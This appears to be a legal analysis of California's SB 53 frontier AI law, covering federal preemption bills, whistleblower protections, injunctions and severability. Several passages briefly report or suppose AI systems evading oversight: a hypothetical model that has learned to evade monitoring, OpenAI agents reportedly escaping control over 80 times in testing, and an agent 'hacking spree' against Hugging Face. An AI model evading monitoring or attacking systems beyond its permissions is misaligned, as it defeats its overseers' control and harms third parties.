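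Bullock regards this bill as the "gold standard" for federal legislation on the subject because it protects warnings about a substantial and specific danger even if no one has broken the law. SB 53 also protects such warnings, but only when the danger meets its high threshold for catastrophic risk. The federal bill has no such threshold and also covers "AI security vulnerabilities," which the House's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) defines as security failures that could let someone steal AI technology.

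An employee would first complain to the Labor Department and could go to federal court if the department took too long. The remedies include reinstatement and double back pay, as in the June draft. SB 53 lets an employee go straight to a state court and ask for a temporary order, which would often be more useful to someone who has just lost a job.

It is unclear whether the proposed act would expressly preserve state remedies. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which protects people who report corporate fraud, does so in one sentence, and a similar sentence in the proposed act would let a California employee use both laws. Even without one, a developer would have little basis for arguing that Congress wanted to take protection away, because the proposed act's stated purpose is to prohibit discrimination against whistleblowers.

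### Whether a federal remedy displaces a state one

The leading case on this question is *English v. General Electric* (1990). Vera English, a laboratory technician at a nuclear fuel plant in North Carolina, complained to her managers and to federal regulators about safety violations. When the company failed to fix a contamination problem, she left radioactive material on a work table and marked it with red tape so managers would see it. General Electric disciplined her for failing to clean it up and later fired her.

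A federal law already protected nuclear whistleblowers, but the Labor Department dismissed English's complaint because she filed it too late. She then sued under North Carolina law for intentional infliction of emotional distress. General Electric argued that federal law displaced her claim, and two lower courts agreed.

The Supreme Court unanimously reversed. It accepted that the federal government controls nuclear safety, but found that a retaliation lawsuit affects safety decisions too indirectly to intrude on that field. The company also pointed to limits in the federal remedy, including a short deadline and no punitive damages in most cases. The Court replied that a detailed federal remedy does not by itself mean that Congress wanted to exclude state ones. In 1992 Congress amended the nuclear statute to specify that it does not affect employees' rights under state law.

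*English* is a strong precedent for an AI employee suing under SB 53. If Congress passed the AI Whistleblower Protection Act without mentioning state law, a developer could not defeat an SB 53 claim just by showing that the federal deadline had passed or that the two laws offered different remedies. It would have to show that the laws actually conflict, and an employer can easily obey two laws that both forbid retaliation. Judges would still not let an employee collect twice for the same lost wages.

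The airline cases are less favorable to employees. In *Ventress v. Japan Airlines* (2014), a flight engineer alleged that the airline had retaliated against him for reporting that a seriously ill pilot had been flying. The airline had ordered him to undergo psychiatric evaluations before he could return to work. He sued under California's general whistleblower statute and also claimed that he had been forced out of his job.

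The Ninth Circuit held that federal law preempted both claims. To decide them, a jury would have had to judge whether the pilot and the engineer were medically fit to fly, and federal law sets the medical standards for flight crews. The court added that federal aviation law does not preempt every retaliation claim under California law.

Other airline cases deal more directly with whether a new federal whistleblower law removes state claims. Congress created a whistleblower protection program for airline workers in 2000. In 2002, the Eighth Circuit treated that program as evidence that Congress wanted to displace state claims about air safety, but it later overruled that decision in *Watson*. The Eleventh Circuit rejected the same reasoning in *Branche v. Airtran Airways* (2003) and let an aircraft inspector sue under Florida's whistleblower law.

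*English* should control an SB 53 case under current law, because Congress has not set federal standards for AI safety or for the people who work on it. The FRONTIER Act would give developers a better argument based on *Ventress*. If a licensed assessor concluded that a company was managing its risks acceptably, the company could argue that a state jury must not contradict that conclusion by finding the model dangerous.

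That argument should usually fail. An employee suing under SB 53 must show reasonable cause to believe there was a danger but need not prove that the danger was real. A jury could accept the assessor's conclusion and still find that the engineer had good reason to worry, perhaps because the assessor never saw the test results that alarmed the engineer. The FRONTIER Act would also list the subjects on which states may not regulate, and retaliation is not among them. Courts often infer from such a list that Congress meant to leave other subjects to the states.

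The case would be harder to decide if a developer fired an engineer for using an unapproved safety test. If federal regulations specified which tests a company could use, a jury might have to decide whether the company had applied those rules correctly. That would resemble the medical dispute in *Ventress* more than the cleanup dispute in *English*.

### Objections from both sides

Critics of regulation object to the federal duties. When the June draft came out, Axios reported that the White House has been skeptical of strict requirements for AI companies. The draft also gives a federal agency broad power to write AI rules, which is hard to reconcile with the March framework. Many observers thought the draft was unlikely to get out of committee because parts of the industry and several members of Congress opposed it, according to ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal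 AI Governance Framework*.

In *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Bloomberg Government, 2026), Obernolte and Trahan replied that AI will be regulated in any case and that the choice is whether to have a clear national framework. The FRONTIER Act also addresses some concerns about small companies, because its heavier duties apply only to developers that spend at least $1 billion over three years.

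Safety advocates and many Democrats object that the federal rules are too weak or the preemption too broad. A safety group said the June draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). House Democrats' AI commission said the draft "does not meet the enormity of the moment." Bullock considered this criticism unfair because no other bill offered a stronger framework for frontier AI.

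Bullock nonetheless opposed passing the June draft as written. He thought its preemption clause would also displace Colorado's new AI law and parts of a Texas law on harmful AI systems, and might displace state rules on chatbots for children. His main objection was that it would block stronger state laws from 2027 through 2029, when AI systems may be much more dangerous. He said he could accept a bill that displaced only state laws on transparency, audits and incident reports in exchange for strong federal rules on the same subjects.

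The FRONTIER Act comes close to that bargain but would leave states more room to set direct safety standards. Its preemption clause covers disclosures, audits and reports but does not clearly cover those standards. California might therefore be able to make a developer test for biological weapons risk but unable to make it publish the test. A developer could argue that such a standard conflicted with the federal framework, but it could not rely on the preemption clause alone.

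The drawback is that federal rules would displace California's with no end date. If incidents showed that the federal reporting rules were too narrow, California could not adopt the wider reporting that Newsom's administration now recommends, and would have to persuade Congress or the Commerce Department to act. Leaving out whistleblower protection also makes the federal rules a weaker replacement for state law, because outside assessors depend partly on staff willing to tell them what a company has left out.

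### Where the bills stand in December 2026

None of these bills has become law. The House referred the FRONTIER Act to two committees on the day its sponsors introduced it, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists no later action. The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027. Any bill that has not passed by then expires, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

Republican Representative Michael Baumgartner of Washington has also introduced the American AI Leadership and Uniformity Act, which would write preemption into federal law, according to Legisletter. The GUARDRAILS Acts in the House and Senate and the States' Right to Regulate AI Act would instead cancel Trump's December 2025 executive order. Canceling the order would remove the instructions behind the Justice Department's task force, but developers could still challenge SB 53 in court.

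After their midterm victory, Democrats plan many AI bills of their own, according to the Reuters report *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026), published by AsiaOne. Trahan's deputy chief of staff said Trahan would pursue independent testing of leading models and clearer liability for companies whose systems cause harm. Neither goal requires Congress to displace state law.

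But Democrats cannot easily pass those bills. Most legislation needs 60 votes in the Senate, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. Trump has repeatedly dismissed calls for mandatory AI rules. *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Londono, 2026), from the libertarian Cato Institute, presents the veto as a reason for Congress to settle on lighter regulation.

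A compromise like the FRONTIER Act is still possible because Trump would get preemption and Democrats would get binding rules for developers. Democrats will have more power to demand that the next version include whistleblower protection, an end date for preemption, and a rule that state duties continue until the federal ones begin.

Congress could also move faster than its record suggests. Ed Mills, a policy analyst at the financial firm Raymond James, told Reuters that a crisis could build enough support to overcome the President's opposition, and that Democrats could attach AI rules to bills Congress must pass every year. Lawmakers negotiating such a bill under a deadline might copy the FRONTIER Act's preemption clause without settling what "new" means or adding protection for employees.

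## What a court ruling against the law would and would not switch off

If a court rules against SB 53, the statute will remain in California's codes, because judges cannot repeal a law. They can refuse to apply it in the case before them or issue an injunction ordering particular people not to enforce it. If a higher court later reverses the ruling, the state can enforce the law again without passing it again. In 1973, a court enjoined an Arizona abortion ban that dated from 1864. After the U.S. Supreme Court overruled *Roe v. Wade*, Arizona's supreme court held in 2024 that prosecutors could enforce the old ban, and legislators then had to repeal it.

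### Who would have to obey an injunction

The Constitution generally stops private parties from suing a state in federal court, so a developer would instead sue an official, who must have some role in enforcing the challenged law. The Supreme Court approved this approach in *Ex parte Young* (1908). A federal judge had forbidden Minnesota's attorney general, Edward Young, to enforce the state's new limits on railroad rates. Young tried to enforce them anyway, and the Court let the judge hold him in contempt.

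Only California's Attorney General can sue for penalties under SB 53's transparency chapter, so a challenger would seek an injunction against the Attorney General. xAI sought a permanent injunction against the same official over AB 2013, the training data law, according to Goodwin (2026). A similar order against SB 53 would remove developers' financial reason to comply. It would not close Cal OES's reporting portal unless it also bound Cal OES, and developers could keep filing reports voluntarily.

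A developer that stopped reporting under a preliminary injunction would be taking a risk, because California might seek penalties for violations during the injunction if it eventually won. In *Edgar v. MITE*, the 1982 case on corporate takeovers, Justices John Paul Stevens and Thurgood Marshall disagreed about whether a federal injunction protects a company from such penalties, and the Court has never settled the question. The agreed order in Colorado avoided the problem by expressly protecting companies from penalties for violations during the pause.

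### Why employees could still sue

An injunction against the Attorney General would not stop an employee from suing over retaliation, because the employee is not a state official and took no part in the federal case. In *Whole Woman's Health v. Jackson* (2021), the Supreme Court considered a Texas abortion law that private people enforced through lawsuits. The Court held that clinics could not get a federal injunction against the state's attorney general or the state judges and clerks who would handle those lawsuits, and it let the clinics proceed only against some licensing officials.

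A developer would therefore have to defend itself in the employee's case. It could argue that the whistleblower chapter is unconstitutional or preempted, and cite the federal ruling. But California judges don't have to follow lower federal courts on questions of federal law, only the U.S. Supreme Court. A federal judge could decide that the chapter is invalid while a state judge awards damages under it, and the conflict might last until the Supreme Court took a case.

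In October 2021, the Justice Department tried to stop private lawsuits more directly by persuading a federal judge to order Texas, including its courts, not to accept suits under the state's abortion law. An appeals court suspended the order two days later, and the Supreme Court dismissed the case without deciding whether the order was proper. The department could try the same thing against SB 53's whistleblower chapter, but it has no settled precedent for doing so.

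### When one developer wins

A federal judge is now unlikely to block SB 53 for every developer at the request of one, as might have happened before the U.S. Supreme Court decided *Trump v. CASA, Inc.* (2025). In that case, three trial judges had blocked President Trump's order on birthright citizenship for the whole country. The Court held, by six votes to three, that such universal injunctions probably exceed the power that Congress gave federal courts in the Judiciary Act of 1789. A judge may give the plaintiffs complete relief but may not extend the order to other people unless that relief requires it.

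Although *CASA* concerned a federal policy, the same 1789 act governs injunctions against state officials. The Court also relied on cases about state and local laws, including a 1975 case in which it said relief could not interfere with enforcement "except with respect to the particular federal plaintiffs."

Some court orders inevitably help people who did not sue. Justice Amy Coney Barrett's majority opinion gives the example of a neighbor who plays loud music at night. A judge can protect the person who sued only by ordering the neighbor to turn the music down, which helps everyone nearby. SB 53's duties are different because California can easily excuse one company and not another. If xAI won, the state could stop requiring a safety framework from xAI and still require one from OpenAI.

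Other developers would have several ways to obtain the same protection:

- They could join the lawsuit or bring their own. A published Ninth Circuit decision would bind the trial judges who heard those cases, so the later plaintiffs could win quickly.
- A trade association could sue for its members. In *CASA*, the Court left open whether relief can reach members whom the complaint does not identify.
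- They could seek a class action, but a class must be too large for its members to join the suit individually, and there are only a handful of frontier developers.

If California lost to one developer, that loss alone probably would not stop the state from arguing the issue again against another. Courts sometimes let a new plaintiff rely on an opponent's earlier defeat, but the Supreme Court does not allow this against the United States. The Ninth Circuit applied the same reasoning to a state agency in a 2005 case about Idaho potato trademarks.

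### When the United States wins

The federal government would have a better claim to an order covering all developers. It can sue California directly, because states have no immunity from suits by the United States. If it proved that federal law preempted a disclosure duty, it would be injured whenever the state enforced that duty against anyone. The injunction in the Arizona immigration case similarly barred the state from enforcing the blocked provisions at all.

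*CASA* leaves California some room to resist a broad injunction, because the Supreme Court described complete relief as the most a judge can grant, not something a plaintiff is guaranteed. If the Justice Department showed harm only from reports about models built for federal agencies, a judge could limit the order to those models. But the Court called the matter "more complicated" when governments are the plaintiffs. Several states had argued that a narrower order would not work because children move across state lines, and the Court sent that argument back to the lower courts. The Ninth Circuit then upheld a universal injunction for the states on July 23, 2025, according to the online guide *Trump v CASA*. The Justice Department could use that reasoning against California.

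The department would have less power to broaden a case that a developer started, because it would generally need its own standing to obtain relief for every developer.

A state can also suspend enforcement more broadly than a court could order. Only xAI and the United States opposed Colorado in court, but the pause in enforcement covered every company. In a joint motion quoted by StateScoop, the parties said Colorado's attorney general "does not intend to enforce" the law until officials had finished writing its rules. California's Attorney General could make a similar promise about SB 53.

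### Why state agencies must wait for an appellate court

Other California officials have less freedom. Under article III, section 3.5 of the California Constitution, an administrative agency may not refuse to enforce a statute because it considers the statute unconstitutional or barred by federal law, "unless an appellate court has made a determination" to that effect. Voters adopted the rule in June 1978, two years after the California Supreme Court let the Public Utilities Commission declare a statute unconstitutional.

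Section 3.5 covers Cal OES, so if a federal trial judge enjoined only the Attorney General, Cal OES would still have to accept developers' reports and review incidents. Neither a Justice Department letter nor SB 53's placement on the Commerce Department's list of onerous laws would allow it to stop. The Labor Commissioner, who heads a state agency and can fine employers for retaliation, would also have to keep handling complaints.

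Section 3.5 of the California Constitution would not excuse an agency from obeying a federal injunction that bound it, because the Supremacy Clause prevails over a state constitution. In *Lessons from California's Recent Experience with Its Non-Unitary (Divided) Executive*, Amar (2009) argues that section 3.5 is consistent with federal supremacy as long as reasonable people can disagree about the state law's validity. If the U.S. Supreme Court had already settled the matter in a case from another state, California could not use section 3.5 to make its officials violate federal rights.

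Two details of the wording could keep agencies enforcing SB 53 for longer than a developer might expect. First, the appellate ruling must concern "such statute," so a win for xAI in its appeal over AB 2013 would not release Cal OES from SB 53. Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers* reported the state's defense of AB 2013 in that appeal. Second, the court must have made a "determination." When the Ninth Circuit reviews a preliminary injunction, it usually decides only that a law is *likely* unconstitutional, so Cal OES could reasonably conclude that it had to wait for a final judgment.

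### Whether SB 53 creates an exception for agencies

Cal OES might argue that it can stop sooner because of section 5(e), under which SB 53 gives way to federal law. Its best support is the California Supreme Court's decision in *Reese v. Kizer* (1988). The Legislature had changed how Medi-Cal, the state's health program for people with low incomes, counted a married nursing home resident's income. It also provided that the change would not apply where it conflicted with federal law. Federal officials refused to waive their rules, so the state health department did not apply the change, and several families sued.

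The court unanimously sided with the department, reasoning that an agency does not refuse to enforce a statute when it follows a limit the Legislature wrote into that statute. But the court read the Medi-Cal clause as requiring the department to follow the decisions of "the relevant federal authorities," not as letting the department decide for itself whether a conflict existed.

That distinction matters for SB 53 because no federal agency has a comparable role in frontier AI safety. California and the federal government run Medicaid together, and a federal agency decides what the program allows. If Cal OES stopped taking reports because its own lawyers thought SB 53 was preempted, it would violate section 3.5. *Reese* would help Cal OES more if Congress passed a bill like the FRONTIER Act and gave the Commerce Department authority to decide which state duties the bill displaced.

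### Whether the Attorney General must wait too

It is unclear whether section 3.5 binds the Attorney General. The provision covers agencies "created by the Constitution" but does not define "administrative agency." Amar leaves open whether a governor or attorney general could claim to be exempt. A JD Supra commentary called it doubtful that California's Secretary of State, who is elected, like the Attorney General, could refuse to enforce a law requiring companies to put women on their boards. The same reasoning seems to apply to the Attorney General.

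Another rule from the state's courts does not depend on the meaning of "agency." It concerns ministerial duties, which an official must perform in a set way regardless of personal opinion. In 2004 Gavin Newsom, then mayor of San Francisco, had the county clerk issue marriage licenses to same-sex couples because he believed the state's ban was unconstitutional. The California Supreme Court ruled that a local official with a ministerial duty generally cannot disregard a statute before a court has found it invalid. The court did not need to decide whether section 3.5 applied.

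Some of the Attorney General's work under SB 53 fits that description, including the annual summary of whistleblower reports that begins in 2027, but deciding whether to sue a developer does not. SB 53 makes a developer liable for penalties but does not require the Attorney General to seek them, so an Attorney General who doubted the law could choose not to sue.

The Attorney General might also decline to defend SB 53 against a challenge. Kamala Harris did this with Proposition 8, the 2008 ballot measure that banned same-sex marriage, and called the decision "well within the authority vested in me," according to ABC7's *Attorney General Kamala Harris turns down Prop 8 defense before Supreme Court*. The California Supreme Court's *Perry v. Brown* (2011) let the measure's official sponsors defend it instead, but in 2013 the U.S. Supreme Court held that such sponsors had no standing to appeal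 in federal court. *Perry* would not help SB 53 because the Legislature passed the law, so it has no ballot sponsors.

If nobody with standing appealed a ruling against SB 53, there would be no appellate decision to release agencies under section 3.5. Proposition 8 raised the same problem. After the sponsors' appeal failed, Harris said that the trial judge's injunction bound all 58 county clerks, although the plaintiffs had sued only two. The sponsors objected, partly because of section 3.5, but the California Supreme Court let the weddings continue. An Attorney General who wanted to abandon SB 53 could try to give a trial ruling similarly broad effect. This would be harder if the injunction did not name Cal OES, which the Attorney General does not control.

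### Which parts of SB 53 would survive

A judge who found one part of SB 53 invalid would next consider severability, or whether the rest can stand. Under section 5(a) of the act, an invalid provision does not affect others that can work without it. State law governs severability even in federal court. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit sent *X Corp. v. Bonta* and *NetChoice v. Bonta* back to trial judges partly so they could consider that issue.

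A severability clause creates a presumption in favor of keeping the rest, but California courts also apply three tests:

| Test | What the court considers |
|---|---|
| Grammatical | Can the court remove the invalid words and leave coherent text? |
| Functional | Can the remaining provisions operate on their own? |
| Volitional | Would the Legislature have passed the rest if it had known that the invalid part would fail? |

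The California Supreme Court applied these tests in *California Redevelopment Association v. Matosantos* (2011). The Legislature had passed one bill to dissolve local redevelopment agencies and another to let them continue if they made payments to fund schools and other services. The court struck down the second bill and upheld the first, even though the two were meant to work together. The agencies were dissolved as a result, which shows that a challenger can win on one provision and end up worse off.

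A single disclosure duty in SB 53 could be severed in much the same way. A large developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" its safety framework. A judge who held that compulsory publication violated the First Amendment could remove the words about publishing and leave the other duties. The company would then have to follow a safety plan that the public could not read. Employees would be most likely to notice a violation, so the whistleblower chapter would matter more.

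The whistleblower chapter as a whole should also survive the loss of the transparency chapter. It easily meets the grammatical test because the two chapters are in separate sections of the act and in different codes. There is also good evidence that the Legislature would have wanted the whistleblower chapter on its own. The bill Wiener introduced in early 2025 protected whistleblowers but did not include the disclosure duties, and the Senate passed that version before he added the duties in July. The final act calls whistleblower protections and public information sharing "key instruments," treating them as two ways to increase transparency.

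A developer could respond that the whistleblower chapter exists to enforce the disclosure duties, and LawAI does describe it as an enforcement mechanism for them. But the chapter also serves a separate purpose by protecting warnings of danger where no one has broken the law. The functional test is harder to meet, because the chapter relies on the transparency chapter in several places.

### The second ground for reporting

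The most important link between the whistleblower protections and the transparency chapter is the protection for employees who report violations of that chapter. If the chapter were invalid, an employer would argue that nobody can violate it. An employee might answer that an injunction against the Attorney General does not repeal the duties, and that SB 53 requires only reasonable cause to believe that a violation occurred. That answer would be plausible after one trial judge's preliminary ruling, but weak after the U.S. Supreme Court had struck the duties down.

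If a court struck down the transparency chapter, the law would still protect covered employees who report dangers, because the Labor Code has its own definitions of catastrophic risk, critical safety incident and covered employee. Suppose a developer skips a test for biological weapons risk that its safety framework requires. A covered engineer could no longer base a protected report on the developer's failure to follow its framework, but could still report that releasing the untested model poses a specific and substantial danger, if the engineer has reasonable cause to believe it does.

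If a court struck down SB 53's transparency chapter, employees outside the law's definition of a covered employee would lose more protection than those within it. They rely on California's general whistleblower statute, which protects them only when they report a violation. Without the chapter, a company that hid an incident or ignored its framework would often break no law.

Without the disclosure duties, the state would also have fewer legal tools for acting on a warning. An engineer could still safely report a danger, but LawAI notes that the Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene when nobody has broken the law.

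### The borrowed definitions

The whistleblower chapter takes its definitions of "foundation model," "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" from the transparency chapter. The definition of "frontier developer" identifies the companies that may not retaliate, and it depends on the definition of "frontier model," which sets the computing threshold. If a ruling removed all these definitions, a court could not tell which companies the ban on retaliation covered.

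A court would very probably leave SB 53's definitions in force. A definition does not force a company to speak or burden interstate commerce, so a judge could block every disclosure duty without striking down the definitions. Even if a judge declared the entire transparency chapter void, the Labor Code could keep the definitions it borrows from that chapter. *Palermo v. Stockton Theatres* (1948) concerned a state law that let Japanese citizens hold property to the extent that a treaty allowed. The United States had since ended the treaty, but the California Supreme Court held that the law had absorbed the treaty's terms and still applied them.

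A court would be more likely to strike down a definition if that definition caused the constitutional problem. For instance, it might find that "frontier developer" covers companies with no connection to California. The court would probably just exclude those companies, because section 5(a) also lets it remove an invalid application of a provision and keep the rest.

### The secrecy of insider reports

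The exemption of insider reports from public records requests is also in the transparency chapter, in a section mostly about incident reports. Losing it could discourage employees from reporting, since a published report might contain details that identify its writer. But a developer would have no reason to challenge the exemption, because it restricts public access to state records and requires nothing from developers. Developers also benefit from it, since it covers the incident reports and internal-use summaries they file.

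If a careless order removed the exemption, the Attorney General could probably still withhold insider reports. California's public records law separately exempts complaints made to the Attorney General's office and records of its investigations. The confidentiality rule for the whistleblower hotline is in another part of the Labor Code and would also remain.

The Attorney General's yearly summary also depends on the transparency chapter, and without that summary the public might never learn how many insider reports the state had received. The duty to consider trade secrets before sharing a report depends on the same chapter, which gives developers another reason to ask for an order limited to the disclosure duties.

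### Four possible outcomes for a covered employee

The table assumes that a federal court has issued the injunction and that Congress has not changed the law.

| Outcome | What the state could not do | What a covered employee could still do |
|---|---|---|
| One disclosure duty enjoined | Penalize developers for breaching that duty | Report a danger or a breach of any other duty, and sue over retaliation |
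| Transparency chapter enjoined | Seek any of the chapter's penalties | Report a danger and sue over retaliation. Reporting only a breach of the disclosure duties would be risky |
| Both chapters enjoined | Seek those penalties, or have the enjoined officials enforce the ban on retaliation | Contact the Attorney General and sue in state court, where the employer could argue that the ban is invalid. The general whistleblower statute would still protect reports that other laws had been broken |
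| Relief for one developer only | Enforce the blocked provisions against that developer | At other developers, use all of SB 53's protections. At the developer that won, the options depend on which of the three orders above it obtained |

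## What happens to reports already filed and retaliation cases already begun

SB 53 could be preempted after an employee has relied on it. Suppose an engineer on the safety team of a large frontier developer in San Francisco contacts California's Attorney General in November 2026. She reports that the company's model card misstated the results of its biological weapons tests. She also warns that the company's internal use of a newer model is dangerous because the model has learned to evade monitoring. The company fires her in February 2027. In March she sues under the whistleblower chapter, and in June federal law preempts SB 53.

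The state already has her report, so preempting SB 53 would mainly limit what officials can do with it. Her lawsuit is at greater risk because she is asking a court to apply SB 53 itself.

### Whether the state could keep her report

The Attorney General could keep the report. SB 53 protected the engineer for sending it but did not require her to. No general rule makes a government return information that someone volunteered under a law that later lapses. Attorneys general also accept such reports without a law like SB 53. New York's frontier AI law had not yet taken effect in September 2026, when the state's attorney general urged AI workers to report unsafe or illegal practices through a confidential portal, according to *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (2026).

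The preemption clauses in the FRONTIER Act and the Great American AI Act draft restrict which laws states may enforce against developers, not which records they may keep. Congress would also struggle to order California to destroy its files. In *Printz v. United States* (1997), the Supreme Court held that Congress could not make local sheriffs run background checks on gun buyers, because it may not force state and local officers to carry out a federal program.

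The reports that developers have already filed with Cal OES raise a harder question because the state compelled them. A developer that won a compelled speech case might seek the return of its internal-use summaries or a court order barring the state from using them. California could cite *Illinois v. Krull* (1987), which involved a detective who searched a wrecking yard under a state law allowing warrantless inspections. A federal court struck down the law the next day, but the Supreme Court let prosecutors use the evidence because the detective had reasonably relied on the law. By the same reasoning, California could probably keep and use the summaries, though *Krull* did not concern compelled speech.

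### Whether the report could stay secret

Even without SB 53's public-records exemption, the press probably could not get the report, because California separately exempts complaints to the Attorney General. The company is more likely to get a copy, because once the engineer sues, she has to prove what she disclosed, and the company can demand the report from her. A judge can limit who reads it and keep technical details out of the public court file.

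An employee who stayed anonymous would have more protection. California's evidence law lets the state refuse to name a person who confidentially reported a suspected violation of a statute, if the need for secrecy outweighs the need for disclosure. This privilege does not depend on SB 53. It applies more clearly to the engineer's allegation about misstated tests than to her warning about the unreleased model, because the danger she described may not involve a violation of any law.

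### Whether officials could pass it on

If SB 53 were invalidated, officials would lose the power it gives them to share insider reports and would have to rely on general law. The Attorney General must already refer hotline calls about legal violations to the appropriate authority. California's privacy rules also let state agencies share personal information with regulators or police investigating unlawful activity.

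Those rules would support sending the allegation about misstated tests to the FTC, which polices deceptive business practices. The authority to share the danger warning is less clear if the warning alleges no violation. Officials could reduce the legal risk by removing the engineer's name, but people might still identify her if only a few knew about the problem.

Once a federal agency receives the report, federal records law governs the agency's copy. The Freedom of Information Act has exemptions for trade secrets and for confidential law enforcement sources, which can include state agencies. But the engineer would have no control over which federal officials read her report.

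### The first yearly summaries

The Attorney General does not appear to have published any figures on insider reports by early December 2026. The first official numbers should come from the yearly summary that SB 53 requires starting January 1, 2027. Cal OES must start producing a similar summary of critical safety incidents on the same date. Both summaries go to the Legislature and the Governor.

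The Attorney General's summary covers only reports that the office has reviewed. If the office has not reviewed the engineer's November report in time for the first summary, the report would belong in the second, due in January 2028. By then SB 53 would have been invalidated. California could argue that it may still produce the summary because the duty falls on its own Attorney General and places no burden on developers. That argument should succeed against a federal statute that restricts only state rules for developers. If a court had struck down the whole transparency chapter, the duty would end too, although the Attorney General could still choose to publish the numbers.

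The Attorney General must leave out of the summaries anything that would compromise an employee's confidentiality. SB 53 covers only a handful of companies, so even a count of reports by company and subject could reveal who sent one. The Attorney General may therefore publish little more than a statewide total.

### What else the Attorney General could do with the report

After June, the state probably could not seek SB 53's penalty for the misstated tests, even though the company misstated them while the law was still in force. A federal ban on enforcement would apply most directly to a lawsuit by the state. Even without a ban, the state might run out of time, because it generally has only one year to sue for a statutory penalty.

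The Unfair Competition Law would be the obvious substitute. It bars unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices in any industry, and the state has four years to sue. In *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), the California Supreme Court let a challenge proceed against Nike's public statements about conditions in its suppliers' factories, holding that they could count as commercial speech. A company's published claims about how it tested a model it sells are at least as closely tied to its product as Nike's statements were.

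The maximum penalty is $2,500 per violation, but one case can involve many violations. In 2022 a state appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh, at $1,250 for each of more than 240,000 violations. A single model card would result in fewer violations than a long marketing campaign, unless the court counted a separate violation for each customer who received it.

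The engineer's report could be valuable in such a case because outsiders can rarely tell whether a published test result is accurate. In September 2026 the Midas Project, an AI watchdog, said that OpenAI may have violated SB 53 by failing to publish risk assessments it had promised (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). Anyone who knows about the promise can notice that a document is missing, but discovering that a published document is false usually requires comparing it with the company's internal results.

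The report would also help the Attorney General decide what to request. California's investigative subpoenas do not require proof that anyone has broken the law, so the office could demand the test records the engineer described. The company could object that the state was using the subpoena to enforce SB 53 after federal law had preempted it. The state could answer that it was investigating deception under a general law.

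The state would find it harder to act on the warning about the unreleased model if the warning revealed no violation. It could argue that the company's internal use is a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with the health, safety or property of many people. In 2017 a state appeals court upheld a public nuisance verdict against companies that had promoted lead paint for homes knowing it was dangerous. But lead paint had already harmed children, whereas the engineer is warning about a disaster that has not happened.

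Private groups could use the same information in their own lawsuits if the engineer agreed to testify. They cannot sue over SB 53's disclosure duties, but they can sue under the Unfair Competition Law if they have lost money or property. Four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under that law in November 2026 (Irreplaceable Education Fund, *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, 2026).

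### The state's lawsuit against OpenAI

Attorney General Rob Bonta is already using general laws in this way. On November 16, 2026, he sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court over the July attack on Hugging Face and similar incidents. The caption of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the Unfair Competition Law and a nuisance statute, but not SB 53. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026) describes the same two claims.

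It is unclear whether the state's case against OpenAI relies partly on SB 53. A breach of another law can count as an "unlawful" practice under the Unfair Competition Law, so the state could rely on SB 53 without bringing a separate claim under it. Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and failed to follow its own internal policies, and both allegations resemble SB 53 violations. But he could also call these practices unfair or fraudulent without mentioning SB 53. If a court or Congress displaced SB 53 during the case, the state would lose only the arguments that depended on it.

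Bonta wants the court to stop the alleged practices, restore money that people lost, and impose penalties of $2,500 per violation on each defendant (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). He also wants OpenAI to give up profits from practices he considers risky (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). An order changing how OpenAI tests its models could affect the company much more than SB 53's disclosure duties do.

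The complaint's introduction quotes current and former OpenAI employees who warned of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term," but it does not attribute the warning to a report made under SB 53. The introduction also says that OpenAI itself told Bonta's office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. An insider report could still have shaped the investigation without appearing in the complaint, since the office has good reason to hide its sources.

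The case also shows why the state might need insiders. California Attorney General Bonta's office served an investigative subpoena on OpenAI in late September, according to its *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). Bonta alleges that OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with blog posts, other public information and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that he accused the company of obstructing the investigation. An employee who knew which records existed could help officials challenge an incomplete answer.

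OpenAI has not publicly argued that federal law preempts the case. In the statement Boone quoted, its spokesperson said the suit appeared to single out OpenAI for a problem that every major lab has identified. There is no sign that the company had responded in court by early December. Defendants in California normally have 30 days to respond after receiving a complaint.

A preemption defense would be difficult under both current law and the bills now before Congress, which preserve generally applicable laws. OpenAI's best argument would be that a judge who ordered new testing practices would be regulating AI development, whatever law the order was based on. A preemption defense does not by itself let a company move a case from state to federal court, so a California judge would probably consider the defense first.

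### How Congress could end or spare her lawsuit

The engineer's retaliation case would depend heavily on what Congress wrote. Courts presume that a new statute does not change the legal consequences of past conduct unless Congress makes that intention clear. In the leading case, *Landgraf v. USI Film Products* (1994), Barbara Landgraf had sued her employer over sexual harassment. While her appeal was pending, the Civil Rights Act of 1991 gave victims of workplace discrimination a new right to damages. The Supreme Court held that she could not use it.

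Under *Landgraf*, a judge follows any instruction from Congress about which past events a statute covers. If there is none, the judge asks whether applying the statute would take away rights that someone had when they acted, increase liability for past conduct, or attach new duties to completed transactions. If so, the statute normally applies only to later events. Venable's *Workplace Labor Update* (1994), a law firm's summary, stressed that Justice Stevens also accepted that retroactive laws can serve legitimate purposes and that Congress may pass them.

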